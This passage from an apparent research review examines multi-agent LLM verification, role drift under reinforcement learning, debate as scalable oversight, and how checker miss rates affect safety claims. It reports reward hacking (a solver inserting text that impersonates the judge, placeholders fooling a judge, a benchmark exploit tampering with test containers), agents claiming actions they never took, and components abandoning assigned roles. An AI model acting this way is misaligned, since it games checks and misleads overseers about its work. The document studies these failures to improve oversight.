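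The most important rule about evidence, and the remedy for an echo verdict, is that the recorded state outranks what an agent says it did. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. In one customer-service task, the database had no record of an identity check. A verifier written without the aids still approved the run because the conversation contained a date of birth, while the verifier written with them rejected it.

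Zhang and colleagues scored the programs by their agreement with each benchmark's official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Unlike the 22.3% figure, this measure counts a missing verdict as an error. All the agents below used the same model.

| Tasks | Same agent without the aids | Best of seven ordinary agents | Agent with the aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
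| Software repairs | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Command-line work | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Unlike the verifiers in *TeamBench*, these mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On the command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the agent that wrote the verifiers more information could make this worse. On customer service, providing the evidence list and rule library without the writing principles lowered agreement to 0.25, because the agent added checks that correct work failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better verifiers than the aided agent on all three sets of tasks where the two could be compared.

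Most of the attempts in this test were artificial, such as an empty submission or a correct one with a damaged file. Real failed attempts may be harder to catch, so how lenient these programs are in ordinary use remains uncertain. The programs also need protection from tampering by the agents whose work they check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three well-known programming benchmarks, because the official tests ran inside a container that the agent could modify. Separate containers would have helped in that case, regardless of their effect on the pass rate.

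### Two ablations of a critic

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of agents to decide whether a generated research idea matched the idea in a published abstract. The verdict served as the reward for training another model, so a false approval would reward bad output. During development, the model being trained learned to submit placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which had the real abstract, supplied the missing idea itself and then approved the match.

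The original panel had a Moderator, an Analyst that broke both ideas into components, a Critic that challenged the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator that decided. Salimi and colleagues tested it on 177 cases labelled by seven experts. Without the Analyst, only 78% of approvals were correct. Without the Evaluator, the panel approved 3.3% of real matches. Removing the Critic did little harm: 89.7% of approvals were correct, and the panel approved 32.2% of real matches. Salimi and colleagues called the Critic and the Moderator expendable and replaced them with a second Analyst. The final panel approved 30% of real matches, and all its approvals were correct.

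The panel did not need a separate agent to challenge the first Analyst, because the two Analysts cross-examine each other. Its perfect record rests on few cases. The published rates imply about 55 real matches, of which the final panel approved about 17 per run. Compared with a single call to the judge, the panel avoided about five false approvals but lost about ten correct ones, which is reasonable for a training reward. However, Salimi and colleagues had tried more than 50 prompts and a range of panels on the same 177 cases, so new cases would probably produce some false approvals.

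Critique looked more valuable in *AutoMETA* (Lee and Ryu, 2026), where agents repeated eight published meta-analyses in cardiology. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. Each agent extracted the numbers from one study, commented on other agents' extractions and revised its own. The median error against the published estimates was 6.4% with critique and 12.4% without.

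The difference is uncertain. The mean errors were 40.0% and 51.6%, but their margins were wide and overlapped because a few analyses went badly wrong in both conditions. The version without critique also had no revision step, so a second look at the source might have helped as much as the comments did. Critique also made some other results worse. Agents dropped studies that their peers had questioned, leaving only two in one analysis. The system then estimated the inconsistency between studies at 86%, while the published analysis had found 0%.

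Even the correction that Lee and Ryu present as an example has a flaw. One agent had recorded a diagnostic threshold of 0.70. A second pointed out that the protocol required 0.50, and the first fixed the entry and changed its result, the logarithm of an odds ratio, from 1.21 to 0.94. But an odds ratio depends only on the four patient counts behind it, and those had not changed. They give about 3.8. The critic was right about the threshold, but the corrected entry passed the protocol check and went into the pooled estimate with the wrong result.

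## Roles that fade when the whole system is trained

Most of the teams described so far ran on fixed models, so any neglect of a role came from how a model responded to its prompt. Developers can also train a team's members together, using reinforcement learning that rewards the system for correct final answers. This usually raises accuracy, but it can change what each member does. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) define role drift as a component ceasing to do its assigned job while the system's final score holds steady or rises.

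In this kind of training, the system attempts each question several times, and the outputs from the better attempts become more likely. Suppose a planner and a solver attempt one question four times. In two attempts, the planner only outlines the steps and the solver gets the answer wrong. In the other two, the planner includes the answer in its outline and the solver copies it. Only those two attempts earn a reward, so the planner becomes more likely to include answers in its outlines. The reward is the same whichever agent found the answer, so it doesn't discourage the planner from doing the solver's job.

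### A reader that ignored its passages

Cao and colleagues' first system answers yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. One agent writes a search query, an ordinary search program fetches passages, and a second agent, the Reader, answers the question. Under its role prompt, the Reader must use the passages and say so if they don't support an answer. Both agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and had some supervised training before the reinforcement learning.

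The researchers tested whether the Reader used the passages by replacing them with ones that implied the opposite answer. For example, one question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California in the real passages, but the altered ones move Mount Diablo to Nevada, so a Reader that uses its passages should answer no.

Before reinforcement learning, the Reader's answer followed the altered evidence 86% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 54%, although the table of final results gives 59%. A Reader that ignored the passages would score about 51%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the search program sometimes fetching the wrong passage, which often made answering from memory safer.

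The loss looks smaller when compared with the original model, which followed altered evidence only 66% of the time. Supervised training had apparently made the model follow such evidence more often, and reinforcement learning then reversed that gain. Final accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the trained Reader reached only 44.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. It must often have given no usable answer, perhaps because its prompt allowed it to say that the evidence was insufficient. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from answering more often.

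A similar pattern appeared in an independent experiment on a single agent that searches medical sources. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) rewarded the agent only for correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. Meanwhile, the share of its claims that were uncited or unsupported by the cited sources rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the researchers replaced its evidence with material about other questions, it still answered 69.4% correctly, because it had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

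### A decomposer that planted answers

Cao and colleagues' second system handles multi-step questions. A Decomposer reads the question and some supporting passages, then writes a list of simpler questions for a Solver to answer. The Decomposer isn't supposed to answer them itself, so if the second question depends on the answer to the first, it should write "#1" in place of that answer. The Decomposer had 7 billion parameters and the Solver 0.5 billion. The researchers chose a weak Solver partly to increase the Decomposer's incentive to answer the questions itself.

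One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer correctly began with the sub-question of where Imperial, Texas, is. But its next two sub-questions named Pecos County, which it had found in the passages, so the Solver had only the last step left.

During training, the share of sub-questions that contained a planted answer rose from 14% to 60%. Most of the rise came after the fourth of ten passes through the training data, when the share tripled in a single pass. Final accuracy rose from 24% to 55%. To estimate how much of that gain depended on planted answers, the researchers had to train the system again while making the Decomposer keep to its role.

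### Measuring what a role prompt does

They define a role by the difference its prompt makes. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Cao and colleagues calculate these probabilities once with the role prompt and once with a neutral prompt that leaves the role out. For a token v, the effect of the role is

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

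Suppose the question is about the population of the country where Mount Everest is located. The Decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue with either "#1" or "Nepal". Their probabilities are 80% and 20% with the role prompt, and 50% each with the neutral prompt. So u is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for "#1" and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for "Nepal".

Only the gap between these numbers matters, because adding the same amount to both would not change the model's preferences. Subtracting their average, −0.22, gives +0.69 and −0.69, so the role prompt pushes the model towards "#1" and away from "Nepal" by equal amounts.

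The training penalty, called Role Anchor, keeps this push close to its original size. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference. At each position, the software takes the five likeliest tokens, compares their centred values in the current model and the frozen copy, and averages the squared differences. The training then maximises

reward − λ × average of (u now − u before)²,

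where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, training could lead to any of these outcomes:

| Outcome | "#1" / "Nepal", role prompt | "#1" / "Nepal", neutral prompt | Push from the role prompt | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| The role prompt stops mattering | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 0 | 0.48 |
| "#1" becomes likelier under both prompts | 89% / 11% | 67% / 33% | 0.69 | 0 |
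| "Nepal" becomes likelier under both prompts | 50% / 50% | 20% / 80% | 0.69 | 0 |

The penalty allows the model to improve as long as the role prompt keeps its relative effect, but it can also miss worsening behaviour. In the last row, the Decomposer plants the answer half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and the penalty is still zero because its behaviour under the neutral prompt has worsened equally. This didn't happen in the experiment, where the rate of planted answers stayed at about 14%, but a developer would still need to test directly for planted answers.

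Role Anchor also assumes that the role prompt works before training starts, but the prompt had only a modest effect in the original models. The Decomposer planted answers in 13% of its sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. The Reader followed altered evidence 66% of the time with the role prompt and 58% with the neutral one. Role Anchor also requires access to the model's probabilities and weights, so developers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

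### How much accuracy the roles cost

With the penalty, the Decomposer system reached 29.7% accuracy instead of 55.0%. It had gained 5.7 percentage points from training, compared with 31.0 without the penalty. Averaged over three training runs, 86% of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 points either way. (The average scores give 82%.)

Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning was drift. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have blocked useful learning, in which case 86% overstates the role of planted answers. The estimate also depends on the penalty's strength. When the researchers varied it, accuracy fell at medium strengths and partly recovered, to 35%, at the highest.

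Their analysis of the changes to the model's weights doesn't settle the matter. The changes lined up with what they call the drift direction only when the penalty was absent. But they defined that direction as the average change without the penalty during the period of fastest drift, so it includes anything else the Decomposer learned at that time. With the penalty, successive changes had almost no direction in common, which would also happen if learning had nearly stopped.

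Keeping the Reader in its role lowered accuracy much less, from 44.7% to 38.0%, and raised the share of answers that followed altered evidence from 59% to 87%. A milder penalty seemed to improve both measures, with 41% accuracy compared with 34% for an unpenalised Reader. However, the unpenalised Reader had scored 44.7% in the main experiment, so the baseline varied by more than the apparent gain. The test had only 176 questions.

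Chen and colleagues made their medical agent rely on its evidence without reducing its accuracy. Their reward gave credit for a right answer only if every claim in the explanation cited a source that supported it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the simpler reward. Accuracy now dropped to 58.5% when the evidence was irrelevant, so the agent's answers did depend on what it retrieved. The agent could earn its reward by reading more carefully, but the Decomposer could not reliably earn its own by writing better sub-questions, because even good ones were often too hard for its Solver.

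### Whether drift matters if the answers improve

A user who wants correct answers may not care which component produced them. The drifted systems were more accurate on the tests Cao and colleagues used, and losing 25 percentage points of accuracy to preserve a division of labour seems hard to justify. The Decomposer's behaviour could also be evidence that the design was bad and that the larger model should have answered the questions itself.

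Cao and colleagues reply that developers divide the work for reasons that a test score doesn't measure. Their case is most convincing for the Reader. A company may add a search stage so that its system stays current when a price, a law or a medical guideline changes. A Reader that answers from memory will do well until that happens and then give outdated answers. The swapped passages simulate such a change, and the 59% and 87% figures estimate how well the two Readers would handle it.

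They also argue that drift makes a system harder to audit. In the Imperial example, the record includes a question about Pecos County but no step showing why that county is relevant. If it were the wrong county, someone checking the Solver's work would see no sign of the error.

The argument about delegation is weaker. A developer may want a large model to plan and cheaper models to do the rest, and planted answers defeat that purpose because the large model has already done the work. Cao and colleagues also say that drift prevents solvers from working in parallel, but the opposite may be true for questions like these. A sub-question that refers to "#1" must wait for the first answer, while one that names Nepal can be solved immediately. They also suggest that the gains may not carry over to a new solver, but they didn't test one, and most solvers can copy an answer out of a question.

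### Partners that stop contributing

Training can also leave one agent with almost no influence on the result. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which one agent plans and monitors the solution to a maths problem and another does the reasoning. Both run on the same model with different prompts, and the training rewards both for the final answer.

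Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both the planner and the reasoning agent had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written, and the researchers call such agents lazy.

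Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each run by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run earn the same reward, each turn of the short run counts three times as much. Early in training, runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them. Zhang and colleagues write that it also favours short runs when both runs fail. But their formula penalises each turn of a short failed run more heavily, so their explanation works only for successful runs.

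Their remedy removes the division by the number of turns, adds a reward for messages that influence the next step, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Pair, not trained | Pair, ordinary training | Single agent, trained | Pair, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
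| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

Ordinary training raised the pair's average score slightly while one agent's role faded, as in role drift. But the pair did worse than a single trained agent, so losing the role probably lowered the score here. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7B pair scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 47.9% with the division by turns restored and 45.3% without the reward for influence.

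These gains don't show that two agents beat one on the same budget, because the comparison did not equalise token use. The pair had also learned to restart by training on extra examples prepared with GPT-4o. An agent's influence doesn't show that it is useful, because a confident mistake can change the next step as much as a good idea.

Methods that train the whole system seldom assign credit to individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogued 84 works, half of them training methods, and found only one that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a given message.

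All the experiments on drift and idle agents used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Chen and colleagues trained two models and found about as much fabrication in the larger as in the smaller, which suggests that a modest increase in size doesn't remove the problem. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a related failure in a model with about a trillion parameters. During training, the model's orchestrator, which can hand work to other agents, tended to settle into doing everything alone.

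The developers added a temporary reward for creating other agents. Because the orchestrator could have earned it by creating agents with nothing useful to do, they also rewarded completed subtasks. They reduced both rewards to zero by the end of training. They kept the other agents' weights frozen, partly because a final score doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. This prevents those agents from drifting, but not the orchestrator. The report is evidence that large models can lose a division of labour in training, but it gives no figures for how often this happened.

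### Correcting messages without training

Agents can leave their roles without any training, as the records of failed runs showed. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) uses the term role drift for this too, and applies it to any message that does another agent's job. Its method, Agent Trajectory Control, works only on the messages, so it can supervise models whose weights are inaccessible. It restricts what an agent can tell the others, unlike the containers in *TeamBench*, which restrict the files an agent can open.

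Each role has a contract that lists required and forbidden behaviour. Before a message enters the shared conversation, the software checks four things:

- how far the message departs from typical messages for its role
- how closely it resembles the work of other roles
- whether it performs an act the role may not perform, such as delegating
- whether it breaks the contract

A model then rewrites the message to fit the role. In one example, an Executor said it would update the shared memory to mark a request as approved. In the corrected message, it said it would wait for the Memory-Writer to make the update and the Verifier to confirm the approval. The software also scores the rewritten message, but in the published algorithm it releases that message regardless of the score.

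In a team of twelve agents on simulated office workflows, the method raised task success to 76.4%, compared with 66.8% for the best alternative, which fixed the order in which agents spoke. An automated judge found 93.5% of messages consistent with their roles, up from 78.2%. The task scores are better evidence than the consistency scores, because the method rewrites messages specifically to appear consistent with their roles.

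Part of the gain may come from revising each message rather than from roles, since none of the alternatives included a general revision step. It is also unclear why the average number of model calls per task rose only from 12.4 with role prompts alone to 15.2 with the full method, which is supposed to rewrite every message.

A check of this kind could probably catch the Decomposer, whose planted answers are visible in its questions. The Reader would be harder to catch, because a "yes" taken from a passage looks the same as a "yes" from memory. To tell them apart, someone has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

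## Debate used to inform a weaker judge

In the debates covered so far, agents with similar knowledge try to improve their own answer, and a simple vote often works just as well. AI safety researchers also use "debate" for a method of supervision. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two strong models argue against each other while a human who knows less than either picks the winner. The winning model earns the reward, and the hope is that honest arguments win most often.

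Evidence against debate among peers doesn't refute this proposal, because the judge lacks something that the debaters have. The proof that peer discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged doesn't apply either, because an oversight judge hears one debater per side and so can learn only from the arguments, not from counting votes. Success in oversight debate also doesn't show that copies of a model should debate one another.

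In theory, debate can help a judge settle questions too complex for it to check alone. Suppose one side claims that White can force a win from a chess position. The judge can't check every continuation, but the opponent can name the reply it considers strongest, the first side can answer, and so on until the judge only has to check the final position. Irving and colleagues show that with optimal play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Checking answers directly covers only the class NP, which is believed to be much smaller. In their first experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

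### Debaters who can read what the judge cannot

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and defended different answers for three rounds. The judge couldn't see the story, but a software tool marked which of the debaters' quotes were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

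| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Judges clearly did better with debate than alone or with a single adviser. The model judge still did much worse than one that could read the story. Human judges seem to have come close to the level of people who could read it, but the 89% for those readers comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would score higher on the questions selected for the debates.

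Debate's lead over a single adviser is less impressive than it looks, because a credulous judge does badly with one adviser. If the adviser is honest on half the questions and the judge believes it 90% of the time regardless of what it argues, the judge is right on 90% of those questions and 10% of the rest, or 50% overall. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one early study was about that credulous. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points to double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer, as a stronger baseline. Any further gain from debate must come from the debaters' responses to each other.

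Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when the speakers were debaters but less accurate when they were advisers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test with debaters trained to win and a judge trained to be less credulous. According to Michael, debate was again the only method in which stronger speakers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

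These results depend on the tool that checked quotes. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a passage, and the judge couldn't tell. The experiments therefore show that a judge can choose well between two selections of real evidence, but not that it can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

### When the judge sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including some in mathematics, logic and science where the judge had all the material the debaters had. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned an answer to defend. When only the debaters could read the article, judges also did better with debate than alone, but no better than judges that could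 read it themselves. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a weaker judge answering alone. Much of the gain in the reading tests therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence from the article, much as agents that each hold part of the information benefit from sharing it.

In another test, the speaker chose which answer to defend. Judges found a lone speaker equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When the speaker had an opponent, judges followed wrong choices much less often, but they also doubted right ones slightly more.

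*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a fairer baseline. A strong model wrote a solution it believed in, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

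| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

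In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false-accept rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic, working through the problem in only 16% to 31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 67% to 82% without one. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues instead say that the judge needs a minimum level of ability for the critic to help. Five pairings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

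Debate is supposed to work even when neither debater can be trusted. This design doesn't test that, the hardest part of the oversight problem, because the critic was free to agree and had no reason to mislead. In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the speakers, this format did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges. The result for the weakest judge raises doubts about debate, which is meant for judges much weaker than the debaters.

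### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. The judges chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no secret text to quote from. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

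The rise is statistically significant, but the final score isn't clearly better than chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. That group also happened to start below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had left every judge guessing at random. The adviser group could not have improved that way.

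Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having the judges talk to each other. Votes weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, discussion after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

Debate had mixed effects on accuracy when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the small Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they are poor substitutes for a judge who lacks knowledge.

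Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2).

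This probably overstates the effect of a typical trick, since Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none. Both debaters might also learn the same tricks in training, so that the effects cancel out. Tricks would endanger oversight more if they helped false claims more than true ones, but the pooled estimate can't show whether they do.

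### Training against an opponent

Most of these experiments used debate to reach a single verdict, although the original proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and the smaller Flash Lite judged them. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

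Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking) by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such text, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key set the reward. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because on real tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower training may account for some of the delay in hacking.

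The critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for rejections. This is role drift, although the critic still did some good as an opponent. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training leads players to manipulate the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. Their limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

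### What the safety-case sketch assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out such an argument for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their argument aims to show that a system trained by debate won't choose actions that could cause severe harm. It focuses on low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't cause severe harm on their own. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the argument depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

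Researchers have tested the reward the most. The training results are encouraging, but they come from math problems with known final answers. Developers would most need debate for work such as open-ended research, where they have no answer key to check the judge against.

Convergence means training brings the debaters close enough to optimal play for the theory to apply. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against one another and found that win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, though stable play isn't necessarily optimal. When they trained a critic with the answer key, it learned to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

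Exploration matters because training can reward only behaviour that the model tries. A model that deliberately avoided its best honest answers might never learn to give them. In the closest test of this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. But they call this a mild stress test, and a model with a learned tendency to deceive could be much harder to correct.

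In an obfuscated argument, the flaw lies in a step that is easy to write but very hard to refute, so an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show why. Theorists have proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained such a pair and report that it never settled into truthful play. Their model had only one billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about capable systems. Buhl and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power, as all real debaters do.

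### Removing or replacing the opponent

Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings are the best evidence that an opposing debater improves a judge's single verdicts, because the judge did worse without one. A second adviser didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain the gain there. They didn't run that control on the logic puzzles. When they removed the later rebuttals and kept the critic's opening statement, the judge's verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases, so the exchange after the opening had little effect on the verdicts.

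Evidence conflicts on whether the critic must be trained alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that an untrained critic was enough, but it imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge favoured. On programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Making the critic more persuasive brought no measurable further gain. The two results may be compatible, because a solver has far more opportunity to learn to beat a fixed critic over a long training run than in a choice among 20 solutions.

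Arcadia Alignment also gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

A stricter test would replace the opponent's objection with one of the same length written about a different solution, much like the unrelated messages in the peer debates. If the judge's verdicts were just as accurate, the benefit would come from a general prompt to be suspicious, which a sentence in the judge's instructions could supply with less computation. A drop in accuracy would mean that the specific objections helped. The test should also include debaters trained to win with false answers, since a benefit that appears only when both sides are honest can't support a claim about systems that might be dishonest.

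## What an ineffective checker does to a safety claim

Developers sometimes count a checking role as a safeguard, arguing that harm is unlikely because one model's error would also have to get past a second model that reviews its work. The safety-case sketch for debate is an elaborate version of this argument, and a promise that an agent reviews every code change before release is a simple one. In both cases, the estimate of risk depends on how often the checker misses an error.

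### The arithmetic

Let e be the share of tasks in which the first model makes a harmful error, and m the share of those errors that the checker approves. The remaining risk per task is

R = e × m.

Suppose the first model makes a harmful error in 2% of tasks, and the developer assumes that the checker catches 90% of them. Then R, the rate of harmful results that get past the checker, is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, or 200 in 100,000 tasks. If the checker instead approves 49.4% of failing work, as the Verifiers in *TeamBench* did, R is 0.99%, or 988 in 100,000 tasks, about five times the developer's figure.

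Other measured rates from the same benchmark give different answers:

| Basis for m | m | Remaining risk if e = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's assumption | 10% | 0.20% |
| All runs, if a missing verdict stops the work | 22.3% | 0.45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini as Verifier | 36.3% | 0.73% |
| Audited tasks only | 38.7% | 0.77% |
| All Verifiers that gave a verdict | 49.4% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as Verifier | 77.0% | 1.54% |
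| No checker | 100% | 2.00% |

These rates are for ordinary errors in coding and data work and may not carry over to other harms. The Verifiers were also compact models that could not run the code. Another checker might be far better at spotting a deleted safety test, or far worse at spotting a slightly wrong drug dose. So the table doesn't rule out a 90% catch rate, but a developer needs evidence before assuming one.

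The value of m also has to be measured on the errors that matter. Suppose a checker reviews 980 minor errors and 20 severe ones, and misses 5% of the minor errors and 80% of the severe ones. It then approves 49 minor errors and 16 severe ones, or 65 out of 1,000. Its overall miss rate of 6.5% is lower than the developer's 10%, even though the checker misses most of the severe errors.

Replacing the first model can change m too. Suppose an upgrade cuts e from 10% to 2%, but the remaining errors are harder to spot, so m rises from 50% to 80%. The risk falls from 5% to 1.6%, but a developer who kept using the old value of m would report 1%.

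Some errors escape for reasons unrelated to the checker's judgment. They may never reach the checker, or the system may release work that the checker rejected. If c is the share of errors that reach the checker and u the share of its rejections that have no effect, then

R = e × [(1 − c) + c(m + (1 − m)u)].

If m is again assumed to be 10%, 5% of errors bypass the checker, and 10% of its rejections have no effect, the term in brackets is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.23. The remaining risk is then 0.46%, more than twice the claimed figure, even though the checker is as accurate as the developer said. Far more than 10% of rejections can have no effect. In one of the mathematics pipelines, the answer changed after only about a third of the reviewer's correct warnings.

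### Why a second checker may add little

A developer with a weak checker might add another. If two checkers each miss 49.4% of errors and their misses are independent, 24.4% of errors (0.494 × 0.494) get past both, and the remaining risk falls to 0.49%. If they miss exactly the same errors, 49.4% still get past both, and the second checker catches no additional errors. Each checker also rejects some sound work. At the Verifiers' pooled false-rejection rate of 6.6%, two independent checkers that could each block a release would reject 12.8% of sound work.

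Two checkers with nothing in common can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 88.8% of the hard ones, or 49.4% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, they miss the same 1% of the easy errors and 78.9% of the hard ones, or 39.9% of all errors. The second checker then lowers the remaining risk only from 0.99% to 0.80%.

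Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voter accepts the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases.

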